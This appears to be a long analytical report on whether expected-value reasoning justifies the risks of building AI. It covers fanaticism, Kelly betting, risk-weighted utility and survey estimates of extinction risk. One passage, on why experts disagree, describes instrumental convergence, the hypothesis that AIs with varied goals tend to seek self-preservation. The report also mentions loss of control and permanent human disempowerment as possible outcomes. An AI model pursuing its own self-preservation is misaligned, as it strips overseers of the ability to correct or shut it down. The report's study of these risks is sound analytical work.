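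### The defence of fanaticism

In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) accepts that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a certain, modest one. He imagines a donor who can either spend $2,000 on mosquito nets, which will certainly save one person, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson thinks it is the better option even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

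He distrusts the intuition against this because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clearly mistakes, but hardly anyone would defend ignoring probabilities that large, so the studies don't establish that ignoring a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is also a mistake.

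One of Wilkinson's arguments against rejecting fanaticism uses the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley. Suppose a woman rejects fanaticism and prefers saving one person for certain to a two-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. She is also unsure how much happiness and misery there was in the Indus Valley, which neither option can change. If she is unsure enough, and the prize is large enough, the gamble gives the world as a whole at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. This is because saving one person barely changes such a wide range of possible totals, whereas the gamble moves a little probability to very high ones. She should therefore choose the gamble, even though she knows that if she learned exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, she would prefer to save the one person, whatever she learned.

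This works only if her uncertainty is enormous. With the type of probability distribution Wilkinson uses, her best guess must have an even chance of being wrong by more than about 500 million lives. The Indus Valley may not have had that many inhabitants ever. Uncertainty about life on other planets is more likely to be large enough, and Wilkinson mentions an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that it is in many realistic cases.

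Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by Wilkinson's argument, because the general principle behind it also counts against fanatics. A fanatic choosing between two separate St Petersburg games, which have infinite expected value but only finite payoffs, has no reason to prefer either. Yet if he learned the result of the first game, he would prefer the second whatever the result was. So he too can predict that he would change his mind if he knew more. Wilkinson's argument is a serious difficulty for people who reject fanaticism, but it doesn't show that fanatics have the more consistent view.

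### Putting a limit on value

Someone who wants to keep multiplying can escape the mugger by putting an upper limit on value. Suppose the value of saving n people is

n / (1 + n / 10¹²).

Saving a few people then counts almost in full, but saving any number of people is worth at most a trillion times as much as saving one. A chance below one in a trillion of saving any number of people is therefore never better than saving one person for certain, and Pascal would keep his wallet if he valued days of life in the same way. The rescuer would stop after 14 of her 2,000 trades, with an 87% chance of saving 100 trillion people.

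The drawback is that enormous differences hardly matter once value is close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice between two coin tosses. The first brings ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads, but one more second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is close enough to the limit, a person should choose the first toss to avoid a chance of one more second of misery.

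A limit on the value of the whole world has even odder results. If great civilisations once flourished in remote galaxies, the world's value could already be near the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would be a trivial improvement. Few people would consider the history of other galaxies relevant to whether they should help the poor.

The choice of limit would also affect the decision about AI. Without a limit, 10¹⁶ future people count for about 1.25 million times as much as the eight billion alive now, but with the formula above they count for about 126 times as much. There is no mathematical reason to set the limit at a trillion, so someone would have to defend that choice as a moral judgment.

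### Ignoring small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The naturalist Buffon had already proposed in 1777 ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day. Monton also argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for rare prizes to average out. Wilkinson answers that this matters less in ethics, where the gambles of many people can average out together.

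Anyone who ignores outcomes below a probability threshold needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. Ten more years of happy life could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and a person who ignored them all would see no value in those years. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest a better version, in which a person ignores only a small slice of probability at the best and worst ends of the range, except to break ties. But under this version, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is still no better than creating one with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

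Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how someone divides it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who note that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death. By Buffon's rule, a driver could ignore that risk on every trip and never wear a seatbelt. Over 500,000 miles, however, the risk adds up to about 1 in 1,000, ten times his threshold. An AI company could exploit the rule by dividing a project with a 2% risk of extinction into a little over 200 steps, each with a risk just under 1 in 10,000. A sensible threshold would have to apply to the whole project, and someone would have to decide what counts as part of that project.

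In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that people don't need to repair the theory if it leads to paradox. They can say "so much the worse for formal decision theory" and carry on without it, as humans have done for most of their history. This suits a sometimes-utilitarian, who can use expected value for hospital budgets and put it aside when a mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. But Schwitzgebel says the tool breaks when values are huge, so people would have to agree beforehand whether eight billion lives counts as huge.

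### When the sum has no answer

An expected-value calculation can also fail to produce any number at all. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, illustrates this with the Pasadena game, which again depends on when a coin first lands heads. The player gains 2 units of value if it happens on the first toss, loses 2 on the second, gains 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

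1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum approaches 0.69 when the terms are added in this order. It approaches 1.04 if two gains are added for every loss, and other orders can produce any total. The game has no expected value because the definition of expected value doesn't specify an order.

Wilkinson thinks the future of humanity may be similar. In his model, people settle distant regions of space that lose contact with one another as the universe expands. Each settlement may found others or die out, and life in them may be good or bad on average. Larger futures are less likely in this model, but their probability falls too slowly to keep the expected value finite. The good futures add an infinite amount and the bad ones subtract an infinite amount, so the total is undefined, even if the model has only a small chance of being correct. Someone who adds up all value everywhere and relies on expected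 value alone could not say that saving a child is better than doing nothing.

One solution is a utility function that flattens out for extremely good and extremely bad futures. Wilkinson prefers to keep the calculation neutral about risk. He removes equal amounts of probability from the best and worst ends of the distribution, calculates the expected value of what remains, and takes the limit as the amounts removed shrink to zero. This method correctly implies that saving the child is better, but it violates the independence axiom. It also leads back to fanaticism, because if the long future is more likely to be good than bad, the slightest increase in humanity's chance of reaching it outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now.

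Someone who rejects fanaticism can object at an earlier step. Critics may say that settlements can't keep multiplying forever, and Wilkinson replies that nobody can be certain of this. That reply works only if a very improbable model of the distant future should affect decisions today. A person who ignores the extreme ends of the range gets a finite answer, and a person who counts only people alive now doesn't have to add up the settlements.

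### Whether AI risk is Pascalian

None of these puzzles applies to the total risk from AI, which many researchers put at several percent and Häggström puts at more than 10%. A 2% risk is 200 trillion times the chance that Pascal gave his mugger and 200 times Buffon's threshold. Most people could dismiss a mugger with a far lower threshold than Buffon's. A critic who calls concern about AI a Pascal's mugging has to show that the risk is tiny, which is a factual question about AI.

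One person or one grant may well have only a tiny effect on that risk. Suppose $1 billion of safety research would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, with every dollar contributing equally. A grant of $100,000 would lower it by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average, the same figure that Häggström took seriously. A donation of $200 would lower it by two in a billion, the chance left after 2,000 trades, and would still save 16 lives on average.

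EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such contributions to voting. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, yet few people think voters have fallen for a mugging. The comparison is good because in both cases many people together produce a large effect. If five million people each gave $200, they would pay for the whole research programme and remove a percentage point of risk. But if a million people each handed their wallets to a mugger like Pascal's, the chance that any of them got anything back would be only about 1 in 10 billion.

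Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) argues that people can ignore tiny probabilities and still give priority to the distant future. If all donors treated their own contribution as zero, none of them would fund research that they all thought worthwhile. This argument doesn't support every project, however. A scheme with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that gives later researchers nothing to build on is a long shot even if the catastrophe is likely.

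The problem also arises when the calculation includes enormous numbers of future people. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour imagines a mugger in a pub who asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The mugger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it, rather than to magic. Suppose that buying the pint lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁵. If only the eight billion people now alive count, this saves eight millionths of a life in expectation, and Pascal's descendant can reasonably keep his money. Counting 10¹⁶ future people raises the expected number of lives saved to ten.

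People who count only the living have some protection against Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome decides the choice. For them, a chance below 1 in 8 billion of saving all eight billion people alive is worth less than saving one life for certain, although this protection weakens if AI might extend those lives enormously. People who count everyone who might ever live must either accept some fanatical conclusions, letting tiny probabilities decide, or accept the drawbacks of a view that avoids them.

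Fanaticism can also count against caution about AI. A developer could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that launching now, and only now, would lead to a civilisation of 10⁴² happy people. That is 10³³ expected lives, far more than the 200 trillion that a 2% risk to 10¹⁶ people puts at stake. A fanatic couldn't dismiss this claim as far-fetched. She would have to argue that waiting gives humanity at least as good a chance of the same future, and the decision would depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger.

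## Whether a good bet justifies staking everything

Following expected value can lead to almost certain ruin, even when no single probability is tiny. In a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used this fact to argue against racing to build AI. He thinks science and technology are bets whose gains far exceed their losses. Leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were losing bets, but society mostly recovered and could keep betting. Pursuing a technology that could kill everyone stakes everything at once. Alexander doesn't rule out such a bet completely, but thinks people have to judge it differently from other risks, however good it looks.

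### Kelly betting

Alexander models the question with a gambler who starts with $1,000 and can bet on a coin once a day at even odds. She is slightly psychic, so she guesses right 75% of the time. Every dollar she stakes returns $1.50 on average, so staking all her money each day gives the highest average result, about $7,600 after five days. But that average comes from a 24% chance of $32,000 and a 76% chance of nothing. If she stakes half her money each day, the average is only about $3,050, but she never goes broke, and the median result is about $2,530.

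The gap grows with the number of bets. This table gives the results after 40 days, when the median gambler has won 30 times.

| Share staked each day | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $111,000 | $45,000 |
| 50% | $7.5 million | $187,000 |
| 75% | $340 million | $19,000 |
| 90% | $2.8 billion | $23 |
| 100% | $11 billion | $0 |

The $11 billion in the last row is a 1 in 100,000 chance of about $1,100 trillion.

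John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the rule for choosing the share in 1956. If the gambler stakes a fraction f, each win multiplies her money by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Her long-run growth rate per bet is

0.75 × log(1 + f) + 0.25 × log(1 − f),

which is highest when f is one half. At even odds, the best share is always the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a 51% chance justifies staking 2% and a 99% chance justifies staking 98%. As f approaches 1, log(1 − f) falls without limit. Kelly's rule therefore never stakes everything unless the gambler is certain to win.

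In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin stresses that this logarithm comes from the way winnings multiply from one bet to the next, not from an assumption about how much people enjoy money. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who stakes the Kelly share will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different share.

A participant in the online discussion *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility* replies that this matters only to people who care about typical results. A gambler who cares about the average will stake everything every time, however many bets remain, because maximizing her average wealth tomorrow requires maximizing it tonight. Kelly's mathematics doesn't prove her wrong, even though it shows that she will almost certainly go broke. The participant agrees that her strategy looks insane to most people.

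### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Kelly's rule is much stricter than Alexander wants. It treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so no prize can make up for the slightest chance of it. Applied to extinction, it would have forbidden the first vaccination, which Alexander supposes had a 1 in 100 billion chance of creating a germ that killed everyone. He accepts that people should sometimes take such risks, and he would find it depressing if the world never tried to build AI. But if extinction is only finitely bad, someone still has to work out how much risk a given benefit can justify, and Kelly's rule provides no way to do so.

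The gambler can also keep her money by not betting, whereas humanity could die out even without AI, in a nuclear war or a pandemic. When every option carries some chance of extinction, all of them are infinitely bad under Kelly's rule, so it gives no way to choose between them. A natural fix is to pick whichever option gives humanity the best chance of surviving, but this could favour AI. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and AI would eliminate them all, the risk avoided would match a one-time 2% risk from AI after about 20 years.

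Jones also uses a logarithm, yet his planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for the sake of economic growth. Kelly applies the logarithm to everything the gambler owns, so the value of ruin is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Jones applies it only to the consumption of people who are alive, adds a constant for being alive, and sets the value of death at zero. On his scale, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6, and a year at 55 times that consumption is worth 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 is worth about 6.7, which is more than a certain 6.

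In Jones's model, the infinite loss comes from extreme poverty. A life on about $100 a year is worth zero, the same as death, and the value of life falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the model implies that a planner would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of leaving everyone alive with no consumption, but would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Jones didn't design the model for such cases, and nobody would defend this as a moral view.

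Setting death at zero is harmless in itself, because the scale has to start somewhere. The important number is the gap between death and life today, which is 6 on this scale but infinite under Kelly's rule. Neither logarithm can determine how large the gap should be, so a person has to settle that before deciding how much extinction risk to accept.

### Bankman-Fried's bet

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to effective altruist causes, became the best-known defender of staking everything. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried felt strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about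 risks to total welfare. He checked that people from the first Earth would not have settled the second anyway, and otherwise raised no objection to playing. When Cowen said repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

Ten rounds of the game give about a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing. The average is 1.22 Earths, which is better than one. After 100 rounds the average is about seven Earths, but the chance that any are left is below 1 in 10²⁹. Each round raises the average by 2%, so a player who maximizes expected value will never stop and will eventually lose everything.

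Bankman-Fried apparently talked this way in private too. Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023) quotes testimony by Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, that he was willing to risk destroying the world on a coin flip if winning would make it twice as good. White's *The FTX trial, day five* gives the odds as fifty-fifty. On those terms the bet only breaks even, so a strict follower of expected value would have no reason to take it.

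In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) records that the judge brought up the coin flip when sentencing Bankman-Fried for fraud. But the judge also said that Bankman-Fried had known his firm was spending customers' money, and that the funds "were not his to use". Spending other people's money without permission is wrong whether the bet is good or bad, and cautious people commit fraud too. The collapse of FTX is therefore weak evidence against expected value as a moral rule, though it is a good reason not to trust one person with the power to apply that rule to everyone else.

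Constantin argues that he was mistaken even by his own standards. He reasoned that the world's problems could absorb hundreds of billions of dollars, so a donor should treat $2 billion as twice as good as $1 billion. But a sensible donor pays for the best projects first, so the second billion does less good than the first. Risking $1 billion on a fair coin flip for $2 billion is therefore a bad bet, even for someone who cares only about total welfare.

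That reply doesn't work against Cowen's game, where the prizes are whole Earths. But playing that game has the higher expected value only if the second Earth is worth at least 96% as much as the first. Someone who thinks that humanity's survival matters in itself may value a second Earth far less than that, and can refuse the game without giving up expected-value reasoning. A total utilitarian can't refuse it so easily, because a second planet of equally happy people doubles the total.

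*Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends the bet by arguing that people don't intuitively grasp how good the prize is supposed to be. This is fair if utility measures preferences, because a person who turns down a slightly favourable flip between "twice the utility" and nothing has shown that the prize isn't worth twice as much to her. But by utility Bankman-Fried meant the sum of everyone's happiness, and someone can fully believe that winning would double that sum and still not want to flip the coin.

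### How accepted risks add up

The offer of a second Earth is hypothetical, but AI companies do make a series of bets by repeatedly releasing new models. Alexander imagines a world that tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going badly. A few people die in accidents, and everyone else lives in safety and plenty. If the ten technologies are instead like AI, with the same odds, the chance that anyone survives is 1 in 1,024.

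Smaller risks take longer to reach the same result. If each release has an independent risk r of killing everyone, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 2% per release, the figure in Häggström's warning, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. At 5% it takes 14, and at 1% it takes 69.

Checking that every release is worth its own risk would not prevent this. Suppose that people have 40 years left and that the releases come in quick succession, each with a 2% risk of death and just enough added life to offset that risk. The first has to add ten months, and later ones a little more, because people then have more years to lose. Together, 35 releases give everyone a 49% chance of 81 more years and a 51% chance of immediate death. This is almost exactly the coin flip between a doubled lifespan and death that Bostrom says few people would accept. Anyone who would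 refuse that coin flip must also refuse some of the releases, although no single release looks much worse than the one before.

A better method is to set a limit on the risk of the whole series and divide it among the releases. Someone who would accept a total risk of 2%, as Aaronson might, could allow each of 35 releases a risk of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent, however. If the 2% reflects doubt about whether this kind of AI is dangerous at all, each safe release is some evidence that it isn't. Suppose a person begins by thinking it equally likely that every release carries a separate 2% risk and that none carries any. After 35 safe releases, she should put the chance that the releases carry that risk at 33%. But this evidence applies to the next model only if it resembles the earlier ones, and a more capable model may be able to do things they could not.

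### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Kelly's rule is an extreme form of caution. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Thoma criticised, is milder because it lets a person give worse outcomes extra weight without treating any of them as infinitely bad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but she wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Ordinary expected utility theory can explain both choices only if the second cup is worth less than the first, which is false for the second drinker. Buchak's theory allows her to value both cups equally and still choose the certain one because she dislikes the risk.

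For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight the person gives to that chance. If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person uses smaller weights, such as p raised to the power 1.5. In the disease case, she gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.354, so an even chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 354 lives to her. She prefers to save 400 for certain, and she does so while counting every life equally.

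The theory can also account for a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function allows both choices to maximize expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 10% of the utility of $5 million is more than 11% of the utility of $1 million, and the second implies that it is less. If $5 million is twice as good as $1 million and r(p) is p squared, Buchak's formula gives the preferred option the higher value in both cases.

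Allais's example resembles the gamble on AI, since a 1% chance of getting nothing makes people refuse a chance at a much larger prize. But these choices violate the independence axiom, and critics say that Buchak's theory lets people make inconsistent plans and turn down free information. Moderate risk aversion also makes little difference to the gamble on AI. With the power of 1.5, the gain needed to justify a 2% risk of extinction rises from ten months of life to about 15.

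### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Kelly's gambler can't end up with less than nothing, but humanity might have a future so miserable that extinction would be better. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) shows that this possibility can reverse the usual advice about existential risk. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life and considers four futures.

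| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can pay to lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to raise it by the same amount through a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Either way, the probabilities of the other outcomes, including a very happy future and a miserable one, change in proportion. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, lowering the chance of extinction has the higher expected value, with an expected gain of about a billion years of very happy life.

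Suppose the donor uses Buchak's formula with a power of 1.5. The 1 in 100,000 chance of the best future gets a weight of only about 1 in 32 million, while the 1 in 10 million chance of the worst gets a weight of about 1 in 6.7 million, so misery counts nearly five times as much as happiness. The future as a whole then has a negative value, and the donor should pay to hasten extinction. On these figures, the advice reverses at a power of about 1.41. A birdwatcher who applies that power, and who enjoys every new species equally, would rather see 38 for certain than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. That preference does not seem timid.

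Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to hasten extinction. He says he is undecided, and expects many readers to reject the moral assumptions instead. He finds that the result holds up well under different estimates of the extinction risk, but less well when the values assigned to the possible futures change. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future nearly three times as good without making the miserable one worse, a donor who used the power of 1.5 would go back to preventing extinction.

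He also argues that the advice might apply to people who like risk. In his example, a mountaineer must decide for eight roped climbers whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone choosing for others should give extra weight to the most risk-averse. Most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too.

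Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent can explain the climbers' case. They add that consulting future people's attitudes makes little sense when present choices shape those attitudes. Suppose a couple's child would grow up cautious in a quiet suburb but fond of risk in the city, and would have an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life in either place. The gamble of being born looks better by the city child's standards, so if the couple should follow their future child's attitudes, they should move to the city, even if both the happy life and the unhappy life would be slightly worse there.

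A practical objection to hastening human extinction to avoid a miserable future applies even if great caution is right. Someone who fears such a future can instead work against its causes, such as permanent dictatorship, war and factory farming. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes a good future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Trying to end humanity might also make a miserable future more likely, since people would not all agree to stop having children and the other methods are violent.

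This reply to the advice is convincing, but it doesn't affect Pettigrew's comparison of the outcomes. A person who opposes AI because she wants to avoid the worst case has to decide whether the worst case is extinction. If she thinks permanent misery is worse, she should be most afraid of an AI that keeps people alive under a cruel ruler. A plan that reduces the risk of extinction by giving one government control of all AI might then frighten her more than the danger it removes.

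### When fear of ruin is a separate reason

Fear of ruin supports caution about AI when a person would also accept it as a reason in other cases. A gambler who follows Kelly's rule keeps some money back because more good bets are coming, and humanity has the same reason to turn down a dangerous release if a safer version will be available later. Even someone who is neutral about risk should count those later chances as part of what extinction would destroy. She can do this without adopting Kelly's rule, but she has to consider the whole series of bets, not just the next one.

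A general dislike of risk is also a legitimate reason to refuse, but it has to be consistent. Suppose someone refuses a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for 20 more years of life, much as half of the Australians in Noetel's survey did. If she values only years of life and uses Buchak's formula, the power in the formula must be above 40. She would then rather save 15 people for certain than have a 90% chance of saving 1,000. Hardly anyone would make that choice, so most of those who refused must have had another reason or doubted the offer.

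A weighting that penalises only the step from certainty to a 1% risk would not apply to her choice, because none of her options is certain. The 40 years she has left are an average, and she already lives with some risk of nuclear war and pandemics.

If she instead applies an infinite penalty for extinction to AI but not to vaccination or crossing a street, her rule only restates her judgment that the gamble on AI is wrong. That judgment may still be correct, but Kelly's formula doesn't support it.

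## Whether the probabilities are good enough to multiply

Deciding what to do about AI requires knowing how large the risk is, as well as how cautious to be. Jones's planner runs a dangerous AI for 40 years if it carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, but never switches it on if the risk is 2%. Published estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than one percentage point, and most of them are educated guesses.

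### Where the estimates come from

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, 59 leaders in the field answered a survey before a conference on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely choose to work on reducing it, so the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction itself below 10%, and another would not count a future without humans in charge as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

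*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a much broader group, 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The median of 5% and mean of 16.2% quoted near the start of this report come from 1,321 of them. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who trusts every respondent equally should multiply by the mean, but someone who thinks the highest answers are careless might prefer the median. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

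The wording mattered too. Another 661 respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice as high, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other rare events.

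*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on the audience at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer rose from between 40% and 60% before the event to between 60% and 80% after it. These people had chosen to attend and, unlike the researchers, were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. After about an hour of talk and discussion, 29 of the 89 people who answered both times raised their estimates and six lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates.

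The lowest estimates come from a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it the best exercise of its kind. The AI experts who took part gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, gave 0.38%.

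| Who answered | Median estimate | Extra life needed to offset the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 8 weeks |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | 15 months |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 2 years |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% | 13 years |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | 40–60% | 27 to 60 years |

The last column again assumes 40 remaining years and immediate death for everyone. That overstates the loss in the bottom three rows, because those questions also covered permanent disempowerment.

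In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named the problem of controlling AI or aligning it with human values, and 11% named malicious use. The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers answered in the summer of 2024.

This 3% is a share of researchers, not a probability of extinction. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already doing harm. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question because they think surveys that ask for probabilities hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their result is good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' main concern, but it doesn't support a low estimate of the risk.

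Differences in knowledge might explain part of the spread. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard of it. This is the hypothesis that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. A single survey can't establish whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read them.

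### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating from past deaths caused by AI would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would be based on today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

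A good theory can sometimes replace experience. Scientists estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and applying physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how well people will control it, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants in the tournament mostly speculated about superintelligence much as anyone else would.

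A forecaster's record doesn't help much in judging their probabilities for rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with a standard scoring rule. The second forecaster could therefore overstate every one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

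They also object on political grounds, because they think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess isn't one.

Narayanan and Kapoor object less to forecasts that people can check within a few years, but such forecasts about AI have often been wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2023 collectively gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Hindustan Times reported that Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median prediction was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, a software task that takes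 a person 3.4 hours. By the time the survey closed in May, a new model had already reached 3.1 hours.

The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Their errors support a general distrust of forecasts about AI, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that estimates of catastrophe are too high.

Their recent work focuses more on what governments should do without reliable estimates. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative but expect people and organisations to adapt to it slowly, which would limit how fast it changes society. They want risk management to centre on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that governments that neglect resilience may have to resort to harsher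 and less effective measures, such as trying to stop AI from spreading. Stronger defences against hackers and engineered viruses would be useful even if AI could never cause extinction, so a government can justify them without knowing the probability of extinction.

Some measures, such as a long pause in AI development, are worthwhile only if the risk is high, and a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to adopt them. Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high.

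In another reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable because others can track who is usually right. This is a good reason to ask for numbers about the next few years, but a weaker reason to ask for the probability of extinction, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasters who had been too optimistic.

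However, a decision may need only a rough figure. If AI would add g years to everyone's life, the gamble breaks even at a risk of g / (40 + g). For one extra year, that is 2.4%, so among the groups in the table only the superforecasters would accept the gamble. For ten years it is 20%, and only the safety leaders and the Harvard audience would refuse. For Bostrom's 1,400 years it is 97%, and all five groups would accept if they counted only years of life for people now alive. Their disagreement about the risk therefore affects the decision only when the benefit is modest, but estimates of enormous benefits are also guesses.

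### Correcting for errors in the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed cluster thinking, gave a mathematical reason for distrusting such estimates in a 2011 post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. Before looking at a new estimate, a person usually has some idea of what to expect from similar cases, which statisticians call a prior. She should combine the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If both follow a bell curve, the best combined figure is

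(σ₀² × x + σ² × μ₀) / (σ₀² + σ²),

where μ₀ is the prior estimate, x is the new one, and σ₀ and σ are their typical errors.

Suppose that, judging by past technologies, a voter expects AI to add half a year to the average life, give or take half a year. She then reads a forecast that it will add 1,000 years, give or take 1,000. The formula gives

(0.25 × 1,000 + 1,000,000 × 0.5) / 1,000,000.25 = 0.50025 years.

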